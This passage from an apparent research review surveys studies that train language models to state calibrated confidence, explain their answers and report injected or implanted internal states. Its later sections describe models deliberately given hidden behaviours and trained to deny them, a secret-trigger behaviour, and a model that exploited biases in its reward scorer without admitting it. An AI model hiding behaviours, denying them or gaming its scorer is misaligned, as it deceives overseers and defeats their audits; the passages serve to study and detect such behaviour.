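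The fall in ECE is partly due to how the test questions were chosen. To balance the levels of consistency, the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed, and these were the questions the model most often got right. Accuracy was 46% on the full dataset but about 21% on the test questions. Before training, the model gave high ratings to almost everything, so this selection made its starting ECE worse. A model that learned to say 21% every time would also have had an ECE near zero.

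A constant rating would have left AUC at 0.5, however. The trained model reached 0.76, close to the 0.80 that the consistency scores achieved on the test problems, so a single rating contained most of the information in ten samples. When the researchers trained a version on raw consistency scores, without converting them to accuracy, AUC was 0.79 but ECE was 0.37. The model apparently learns to tell right answers from wrong ones by learning how consistent its answers are, and the conversion only corrects the scale.

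This distinction helps explain the results on new subjects. After training on all three datasets together, GPT-4.1-mini improved modestly on medical questions (AUC from 0.71 to 0.75, ECE from 0.23 to 0.18) and legal ones (AUC from 0.58 to 0.63, ECE from 0.33 to 0.20). On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18, probably because the conversion from consistency to accuracy no longer fitted. A consistency of 0.8 may mean 35% accuracy on hard questions with ten options, but TruthfulQA has only two options per question and the model got 81% right.

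The training examples must also include questions on which the model should be unsure. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B following a plan registered before the data were collected. The target confidence depended on how many of ten sampled answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching wrong answers, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right. This excluded 893 of 2,000 questions, including almost all of those with low targets. After training, the model's AUC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

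Cacioli then departed from the plan and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised AUC to 0.774. Training with randomly shuffled targets gave an AUC of only 0.501, so practice with the format alone was not enough to produce the gain. The model already had the necessary information, since a probe on its activations had reached 0.837 before any training. But the new ratings were almost all either 5% or 95%. Training also changed the answers, and accuracy fell again, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The improvement in AUC still needs a replication planned in advance.

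### Rating one answer and choosing between two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The target was the question with the higher consistency score. They then tested each trained model on both tasks. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's results on subjects outside the training data. The score for ratings is AUC, and the score for choices is the share of pairs in which the model chose the question with the higher consistency score. Chance is 0.5 for both.

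| Task and subject | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on choices | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Rating, law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Rating, misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Choosing, medicine | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Choosing, law | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Choosing, misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

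Training on either ratings or choices improved only the task the model was trained on. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines, not as two ways of reporting one uncertainty signal.

Both tasks concern the chance of being right, and their targets came from the same consistency scores, so any gain in a shared confidence value should have shown up in both. Since there was no transfer even between tasks this similar, we have less reason to expect a gain in confidence to spread to something as different as stated reasons.

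The failure to transfer does not prove that the tasks use separate signals, since training may have changed only how the model turns a signal into a reply. The tests in the table also changed both the subject and the task, and training on ratings raised AUC on new subjects by only about 0.05 even when the task stayed the same. The results were precise enough, though, to show that a transfer of even half that size is unlikely. On the subjects used in training, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings improved slightly after training on choices, with AUC on the expert questions rising from 0.52 to 0.60. Llama showed no consistent gain.

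The two tasks also differ in timing, because the model rates its confidence after answering but chooses between questions before answering either. In the experiments on Gemma 3 27B, the evaluation behind the rating formed only once there was an answer to evaluate. If GPT-4.1-mini works similarly, training on ratings could improve its use of an evaluation that does not yet exist when it has to choose. Training on one task could then fail to improve the other even if both rely largely on the same mechanism. Asking the model to choose after it has answered both questions would test this explanation.

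Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini the best scores in the table. In Llama 3.1 70B, joint training improved ratings on new subjects by a similar amount, but choices were slightly worse than after training on choices alone (0.66 against 0.69). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that joint training encourages partly shared representations of uncertainty. That could be true of GPT-4.1-mini, but some of the gain may come from the more varied examples that joint training provides by combining two sets.

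### From delegating to stating confidence

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained the model on a Delegate Game like Ackerman's, in which it either answers a question or hands it over. The only training labels were "answer" and "delegate", yet the model's stated confidence also improved.

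Here, "improved" means that the ratings agreed better with the model's own uncertainty. The researchers measured this uncertainty in a separate run, from how the model spread its probability over the answer options. Steyvers and colleagues instead judged ratings by whether the answers were right. A model could get better at reporting its uncertainty without getting better at spotting its errors, particularly if it is often certain of wrong answers. So training on choices might have brought GPT-4.1-mini's ratings closer to its own consistency without improving their AUC. But the difference in measures can't explain why training on ratings failed to improve choices, because Steyvers and colleagues compared the model's choices with its consistency.

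Differences between the tasks may matter more. A model delegates or rates one question at a time, but to choose, it must assess two questions and compare them. Delegation may also be a relatively direct way to express uncertainty. Ackerman found that most models' decisions in the Delegate Game were more closely related to their uncertainty over the answer options than their stated ratings were. Training on these decisions could therefore strengthen a signal that the models had been using poorly in their ratings.

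The model's activations also support this account. As training progressed, the activations that Llama 3.1 8B used to produce its rating contained more information about its uncertainty over the options. The directions for stated confidence and answer certainty were aligned, and interventions changed the ratings with little effect on accuracy. Miao and Ungar found nearly orthogonal directions for confidence and accuracy, which is compatible with this result because a model can be certain of a wrong answer. The study is good evidence that a rating and a decision can share an internal signal, though only in one fairly small model.

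*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer between another pair of closely related tasks. The researchers asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Each pair of replies earned one point for a right answer and one point if the "yes" or "no" matched whether the model had answered correctly. To train the model, they made many copies of it with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the original weights towards those of the copies that scored well.

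In Qwen2.5 3B, the d′ of the yes-or-no replies rose from 0.29 to 1.02, so they separated known from unknown answers much better. The researchers then used a prompt that never appeared in training, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it lacked the answer. Agreement between these replies and the model's success rose from 59.9% to 78.1%. A stricter measure, which counts a question only if the model's success, its yes-or-no reply and its use of "I don't know" all agree, rose from 28.9% to 59.7%. This measure is more informative because a model can raise simple agreement just by declining more often. The trained model answered 51% of the questions correctly, so claiming to know everything, or nothing, would have scored no more than about 51%.

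Park and colleagues also tested whether the model was only recognising familiar topics. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Familiarity from before the experiment can't explain this, because the events were fictional. But the model had trained on half of the fictional questions and answered about half correctly. If the two halves largely overlapped, it could have succeeded by recognising questions it had seen, without checking whether it could recall the answers.

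### Agreement and accuracy as separate lessons

When training succeeds, it isn't obvious what the model has learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy here is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The researchers compared the predictions with both this accuracy and the model's consistency, which they calculated directly from the probabilities:

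consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

where p is the set of probabilities for the M options and H is their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on held-out topics. This comparison exaggerates the improvement in self-report, because the experiment read the trained models' predictions with a linear probe instead of asking for them in words. The trained models could also no longer answer the questions, so the original models supplied the answers.

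On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on questions where the model consistently picked the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Training had covered easy addition and harder multiplication, so the held-out arithmetic topic, easy multiplication, was closer to the training data than the medical test topics, such as ophthalmology.

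Yax and colleagues suspected that distance from the training data mattered, so they tested every model on every dataset. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Predictions on individual questions were also closer to accuracy when the question resembled the training data, and closer to consistency otherwise. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

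The researchers compare learning to predict consistency to first-person knowledge, and learning to predict accuracy to third-person knowledge. In their comparison, a model can assess its consistency on any question from how concentrated its own beliefs are. To predict its accuracy, it has to learn which topics it does well on, as an outside observer could from its record. The third-person part is convincing because the gains in accuracy tracking were mostly limited to questions like those in training. The first-person part needs another test. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others, so a second model might predict the first one's consistency just as well from the question alone, which would rule out privileged access.

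The results fit well with those of Steyvers and colleagues. In their experiment, training on raw consistency scores was enough to improve discrimination, and the improvement transferred to TruthfulQA, but calibration did not. In both experiments, what models learn about how consistent an answer is seems to generalize more widely, while how accurate an answer with a given consistency is likely to be depends on the subject.

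Training of this kind therefore misses errors that a model makes consistently. A model that answers Sydney in all ten samples when asked for Australia's capital is as consistent as one that answers Canberra every time. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. However, their models made predictions before answering. Gemma 3 27B caught about a third of its own errors when it could check the finished answer, so some consistent errors may become detectable after the model has answered.

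### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for its confidence directly, without a target for each question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with the reward

R = 2py − p²

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is q, its average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. With a 60% chance of being right, for example, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.27. The model also earns more by answering correctly, so it has no reason to give wrong answers on purpose.

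On a set of very hard mathematics problems, AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.902. Wu and colleagues then tested the model, without further training, on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. AUC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, and a smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459. Accuracy remained about 6%, so the model had not learned the facts. They conclude that the model learned a transferable skill that is independent of factual knowledge.

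The gain in AUC is good evidence of transfer between subjects, but the model remained badly overconfident, with ratings on SimpleQA still around 46 percentage points too high on average. The reward for accurate confidence may also not explain all of the gain. On the mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, raised AUC from 0.715 to 0.786. The SimpleQA results omit that model's stated confidence, so it is unclear how much of the transfer would have occurred without the confidence reward.

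Wu and colleagues also measured confidence with a critic, a network that learns to predict the reward during training. The ranking of answers by confidence again transferred better than the confidence values themselves. On SimpleQA, the critic separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the stated ratings did (0.734), but its calibration error was much higher (0.665).

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, added a self-assessment to the training. The model attaches a confidence score to each sentence of its answer, and the researchers compare these scores with the model's consistency across samples. They also ask the model to predict how good this match will be. The accuracy of that prediction is

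Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

When an answer's scores match better than average, the researchers multiply the part of the training signal that rewards the match by 1 + Z. The model therefore learns most from answers where it reported its confidence well and correctly judged that it had.

Training used 2,000 trivia questions, and testing covered ten datasets, with the match scored on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training with the self-assessment raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 0.54 to 0.83. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score on the trivia dataset from 0.53 to 0.75 but lowered its average across all ten to 0.51. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods were closer, at 0.84 with the self-assessment and 0.77 without it.

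Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the model's better awareness of its own performance. A simpler explanation for some of the gain could be the extra weight that the formula gives to good matches. If the model predicts a match of 0.5 when the actual match is 0.8, Z is still 0.91, so the reward is multiplied by 1.91 instead of 2. Even an error of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 1.75. In practice, then, the method nearly doubles the reward for good matches whether or not the model assesses itself accurately.

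The improved match also means that the model better reports how consistent its answers are, not how likely they are to be correct. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time, with full confidence, would still get a perfect score for the match, although the reward has separate terms for accuracy and for calibration against accuracy.

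## What improves when models are trained to explain themselves or report internal states

Researchers can set a training target for a confidence rating by sampling ten answers and counting how many agree. Explanations are harder to train because the ten answers don't show why the model chose any of them. Researchers therefore use cases where they can establish the cause themselves, by implanting a preference, removing a hint to see whether the answer changes, or altering the activations directly. They can then train the model on accurate reports and test it on causes it wasn't trained to report.

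### Reports of implanted preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, implanted preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with the design that Atkinson and colleagues later used, in which each of 100 characters has random tastes. Macbeth, for example, is shopping for a condo and weighs five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. He picks the option with the higher score:

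score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where x₁ to x₅ are the option's values on the five attributes and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. The models trained on 50 choices for each character.

The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had actually learned, and compared these with the weights it reported. The correlation was 0.54 in GPT-4o and 0.50 in GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which had not trained on the choices, had almost no correlation with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

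In a second round, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the reports themselves, giving each model the correct weights for half of the characters and testing it on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers know of in people is about 0.80.

To test whether the models had learned to report only implanted preferences, the researchers used 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on preferences they already had, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. Training on the implanted preferences improved these reports too, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

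Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. While learning Macbeth's choices, a model might also have stored the fact that he dislikes high ceilings, which it could then state like any other fact about him. It could therefore report the weight correctly without examining how it decides, and the second round of training would just make such facts easier to retrieve.

Atkinson and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this account. Their smaller models learned to choose well but never learned to report accurately, so training on choices does not automatically store a fact that the model can state. But if a model uses a stored fact about Macbeth to decide and reports the same fact, its report is hard to distinguish from introspection.

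The stored-fact account doesn't explain the gain for new characters, because nobody had implanted their preferences. But a model can use general knowledge about Jean Valjean both to choose his cereal and to describe the choice. Some of the gain might come from learning to express such knowledge as numbers, such as giving an attribute the character dislikes a negative weight instead of a small positive one. Singh and colleagues also point out that an observer who could sample a model's choices could estimate these kinds of weights. To show that the training improved access to private information, researchers would need to compare the model with an observer that had learned from the same data.

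### Comparing a model with an outside observer

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses without writing the responses first. Each model predicted its own outputs better than another model did. This suggests that the model uses some internal signal, since both models can learn from the same record of behaviour. But the signal need not be about what caused the response. Plunkett and colleagues note that a model could succeed by silently working out its response and then reporting the feature.

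Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the comparison to the causes of a model's answers. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A". The researchers then trained two models, a copy of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to say whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

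In a second task, the trained models had to predict how replacing some of Qwen's activations would affect its answer. The researchers had Qwen complete a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and swapped in some activations from the same sentence about Rome. The trained models received these replacement activations as part of their input. The table shows how often each model got the whole explanation right.

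| What the model had to predict | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a hint | 8.9% | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Effect of replacing activations | 5.0% | 64.0% | 54.1% |

Before training, Qwen reported in only 8.6% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, although the researchers had balanced the cases so that it would in about half. Training therefore corrected a strong tendency to underreport the influence of hints, but Llama still did much worse than Qwen after the same training.

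In a third task, models described what directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B represent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100, compared with 70 for Qwen and 64 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative, scored 77. The 70B model reached 74 after the researchers trained a conversion between its activations and those of Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues conclude that a model explains activations better when they resemble its own.

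Singh and colleagues object that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own system of activations while any other model has to learn a translation. The scores of Llama 3 8B and the converted 70B model support this objection for descriptions of directions. In the hint task, however, Qwen and Llama both read ordinary text, so Llama had nothing to translate. Qwen could still have succeeded by working out how it would answer without the hint, which is easier for Qwen than for Llama. Its advantage is therefore good evidence of privileged access to its own answers, but weaker evidence that it can observe a hint's influence.

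In September 2026, other researchers tested the same two models and found no self-advantage. To study causes that nobody had planted, they had an AI agent search a model's replies to thousands of real prompts for surprising behaviour. The agent then edited the prompts until it found the cause. In one case, a Gemma model kept misreading the range of a simple function. The error almost disappeared when the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

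The researchers trained models on these findings in two ways. In counterfactual prediction, the model read about a behaviour and a proposed prompt edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. In open-ended explanation, it described the cause of the behaviour in its own words and suggested edits to test that explanation.

The gains in counterfactual prediction carried over to hint tests, which weren't in the training data. Both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B became better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer. Their open-ended explanations improved much less. On the hint tests, only Qwen3.5-397B's explanations improved notably, from 0.59, which was near chance, to 0.68. When other models predicted the effects of edits, reading the explanations made the weaker ones more accurate and the stronger ones less accurate.

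To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, then repeated this with data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Both did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the transcripts. So a model can get better at predicting the causes of its behaviour by learning what usually influences models like it.

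The researchers are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. One possible reason is that the answers in the hint task were single letters, which Qwen could work out silently as it read the question. The later study was about behaviour in full replies, and a model can't work through several full replies before it answers yes or no. This explains at most part of the difference, because Binder and colleagues also found no self-advantage when models predicted whether a hint would influence them.

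### Explaining new behaviour and using new styles

Training a model to explain itself can change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If researchers record how a model responds to hints and then train it on those records, its responses may shift and leave the records out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether Qwen3-8B would then describe its old behaviour or its new one. They trained the model to reduce

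loss = error in explanations + λ × change in behaviour

where λ sets how strongly the training penalises changes in behaviour.

With the penalty, the model's behaviour still changed somewhat, and its explanations changed with it. When the old records conflicted with the new behaviour, the model described the new behaviour in 79% of cases on the hint task, 82% when explaining whether a first-person account would make its moral judgment more favourable, and 63% when explaining whether a user's stated role would affect a refusal. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old records better.

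The researchers then looked for a mechanism shared by answering and explaining. They took two questions with the same hint but different answers and patched activations from one into the other at many layers and token positions, once while the model was answering and once while it was explaining. Patches that changed the answer usually changed the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty.

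Some of this correlation comes from the design, because the explanation prompt repeats the original question. A patch that changes how the model processes the question will affect both its answer and its explanation. But both models got the same prompts, so this can't account for the difference between them. The stronger correlation is therefore good evidence that this kind of training can make explanations rely more on the computation that produces the answer. The model might be working out its answers and comparing them, as it might in the hint task of Li and colleagues.

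Guo and colleagues propose that the effect depends on how well the training explanations match the model's behaviour during training. When they added random errors, the effect appeared only if at least about 70% of the explanations were correct. But it also appeared when they trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, only 53% of which matched Qwen's own behaviour. Qwen's accuracy in explaining itself did fall, from 88% to 69%. So the effect can't depend only on how many explanations match. Errors that follow another model's consistent behaviour may do less harm than random ones.

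Qwen could also explain behaviour that it had learned separately. The researchers trained it to give particular answers to nonsense questions, without any examples of how to explain those answers. It then explained how hints affected its answers to those questions with 90.5% accuracy. A model trained only on the ordinary questions predicted this behaviour at chance. Stored facts about the model are a hard way to explain this result, because nobody had taught it how hints affected its new answers.

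Each of these models learned to explain one type of cause in a fixed format. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested whether training in one format improves others. Their models, Tulu 2 7B and 13B, classified short texts, such as judging whether "I hate waking up early" is positive or negative. The researchers found the most influential word by blanking out each word in turn:

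influence of a word = P(prediction | full text) − P(prediction | text without the word)

They used this word to construct explanations in three styles. One names the word ("hate"), another repeats the sentence with the word blanked out, and the third replaces the word with one that should change the classification ("I love waking up early"). An explanation passes the test if the corresponding edit changes the model's classification.

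On the sentiment task, training the 13B model in each style raised the share of explanations that passed from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing. Training in one style also tended to improve the others. But when the same model judged how two sentences were logically related, training lowered the share of successful replacements from 24.3% to 19.2%. Only naming the word transferred reliably to a new classification task.

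Steyvers and colleagues found no such transfer between their two confidence tasks. The three styles in the experiment by Doi and colleagues have more in common, because each requires the model to find the same word and then do some simple editing. So the transfer between styles probably shows that the models learned to find influential words, not that they gained a general ability to explain themselves.

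The models may also have used general knowledge to find those words, since almost any reader would guess that "hate" matters in a judgment of sentiment. After training on sentiment, the 13B model chose suitable words for news topics, such as "Iraq" and "Google", so it had not just memorised a list, but an outside reader could choose those words too.

### Locating an injected concept

Concept injection provides an exact target for training because the experimenter knows what changed and where. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained three small Llama models to identify which of ten numbered sentences had received an injection. The researchers then tested whether the training generalized by asking the models which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The table gives results for models trained with concept vectors injected at random layers, averaged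 over many layers and injection strengths.

| Model | Finding the sentence, before | After | Finding the stronger injection, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Training clearly improved the models' performance on the task they practised, especially for the 1B model. The larger models already located injections perfectly at their best layer and strength, so training mainly helped them succeed at more layers and strengths.

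The evidence for transfer is much weaker. Hahami and colleagues emphasise a version of the 1B model that also learned to name the injected concept. Its average score on the strength task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Every pair of sentences appeared twice with the strengths swapped, so the untrained model's 30.2% means it usually chose the weaker injection. On average, training removed this error without teaching the model to identify the stronger injection.

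At the most favourable layer and strengths, though, the trained 1B model scored 100%, up from 49.9%, so it had learned something it could use to compare injections in some conditions. Its average was near 50%, so it must have chosen wrongly in others.

The training examples strongly affected what the models learned. Llama 1B reached only 14.9% on the sentence task when the researchers trained it with random noise in place of concept vectors, and 28.2% when they made every injection at the same layer. Varied injections seem to prevent the model from learning to recognise one particular disturbance. Even then, the model may be using a fairly simple trace. Rubin and colleagues found such a trace even in a network with random weights.

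Training a model to name an injected state is a little like training a probe, except that the model's own later layers read the activations. Success shows that the information is available, but not that the model would otherwise report it. In an extreme example, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state representing pain, which changed the model's behaviour and remained readable where the model formed its answer. The researchers could train the model to name the state without error, but when they asked in other ways, it reported pain more often than in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

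A report can also change when the state it describes is manipulated, yet not be specific to that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) had models rate their emotional states numerically during conversations. Steering activations along emotional directions changed the ratings as expected, but a rating was often more strongly associated with a probe for another concept than with the probe for its own. Larger models did not give more specific ratings.

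If two states usually occur together, a model trained to report one can learn to do so by reading the other, and its reports will look accurate until the states stop occurring together. Researchers could counter this by training on examples in which an intervention changes one state and leaves related states alone, so that training rewards only reports that track the intended state.

### Adapters that describe hidden behaviour

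Models can also learn to describe habits they acquired in training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. For example, one downplayed the risk of fire, and another mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject. They trained a single adapter that makes each version describe its own behaviour, then added it to models with behaviours it had not been trained on.

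The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained to deny them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Another model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its replies. It reported 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and two without, but it never reported that it was trying to get higher scores.

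The adapter probably helps models express information they already have. In Qwen3-14B, adding a trained vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. A very small adapter at one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. These changes seem too small to contain separate knowledge of many behaviours, so most of the information must come from the model itself. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B had a similar effect on its reports of injected concepts.

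Models with the adapter also often describe behaviours they don't have. When the researchers added it to the original Llama model, many of the behaviours the model reported came from the adapter's training examples. The adapter also worked less well for behaviours that were present before its training began. Models described these in 8 to 10% of replies, compared with 22 to 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours later. Shenoy and colleagues therefore don't claim that the adapter produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

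In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that such adapters are also inconsistent. They tested one on seven hidden behaviours in Qwen3-14B, such as switching to French after a secret marker. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviours to zero for others. For behaviours that it never reported correctly, the model confidently described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time.

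Their alternative is to train a new adapter for each model. They compare the model's activations on its training data with its activations on ordinary prompts, and take the average difference as a direction for the hidden behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. But they use the training data to find the signal and then strengthen it, so much of the connection between the signal and the report comes from outside the model, as it did when Miao and Ungar used a probe to correct stated confidence.

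Accidental changes are a harder test, because no one has chosen a behaviour for the model to describe. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 public models that other developers had adapted for various purposes. They used 1,523 test prompts to measure whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests than the model it came from. They then trained adapters to report these changes, and the adapters generalised to new models and new categories of harm.

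The researchers also patched activations to find what determined the verdict. It depended mainly on late-layer outputs from the original model's weights, and less on the adapters. Those late layers receive activations that the later training has already altered, so their outputs could still carry information about the change. But the result doesn't show how much the models detect their own changes rather than rely on expectations about which changes are common.

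### Training one kind of report and testing another

These experiments show transfer to new questions, behaviours and formats, but almost all of it is within one kind of self-report. No published study appears to have trained a model to state calibrated confidence and then tested whether its stated reasons became more faithful, or the reverse. Plunkett and colleagues treat confidence as a separate subject, because a model can rate its answer as correct without having information about how it produced that answer. They tested only whether their training helps models describe choices between options with several attributes.

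The closest result concerns reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), researchers sampled several solutions to each problem and calculated the share that were right. They trained the model to state this share as its confidence after writing its reasoning and answer. The training corrected only errors in the stated confidence, but the model also began to check its work in its reasoning.

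So training confidence can change the reasons a model gives. A model that checks its work might also become more likely to notice that it has relied on a hint. But checking whether an answer is right is different from reporting what caused it. A model could find a sum in some other way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, and then verify it by carrying digits. To find out whether training made the model's reasons more faithful, researchers would need to plant a cause for its answer and see whether the model reports it.

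Research on confidence training gives limited grounds for expecting it to improve a model's explanations of its answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training lowered a model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049. The researchers used the logit lens to examine the activations behind the model's confidence figure and found that the main changes were in the late layers, where the model turns an existing signal into words. If calibration training mostly adjusts this last step, it would not give the model better information about why it gave its answer.

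The nearest test for internal-state reports is by Macar and colleagues, who trained models to use tentative wording. This had no clear effect on how well the models detected injected concepts. The training rewarded tentative wording whether or not the model had reason for doubt, so it provides little evidence about calibration.

Honesty training is another possible link, because it could improve several kinds of report at once if models have accurate information about themselves but have learned to withhold it. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe a method called Split Personality Training, which adds a second, honest persona to review a model's replies. It detected 96% of cases in a test with hidden objectives in Llama 3.3 70B. That is a strong result for one type of report, but it doesn't establish that the same training improves calibration or explanations of ordinary answers. Honesty training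 also wouldn't help a model describe steps it keeps no record of.

In the hint task, confidence reports and explanations could also share a signal, the model's uncertainty about its answer. A model is more likely to follow a hint when it is unsure, so it could use its uncertainty to predict whether the hint changed its answer. Training on the effects of hints might then improve how it uses that uncertainty when it states its confidence. This would be real transfer between two kinds of report, but it would not require the model to have access to what caused its answer. The link Mayne and colleagues found between confidence and useful explanations in proprietary models could arise in a similar way.

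A direct test would train two copies of one model, the first on accurate confidence targets and the second on shuffled ones, as Cacioli did, so that both practised the format but only the first learned anything about its answers. Researchers would then give both copies tests on which a change of tone can't improve the score. For explanations, they could measure whether the model distinguishes hints that changed its answer from hints that didn't, using questions on which it was equally confident. For internal states, they could ask it to locate an injected concept.

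The reverse test would be to train a model to predict the effects of hints and then measure the AUC of its confidence on questions without hints. The method of Guo and colleagues would be a good starting point because it already makes answering and explaining rely on much of the same computation. If confidence also improved, researchers could patch the activations that answering and explaining share and see whether the model's confidence changed too.
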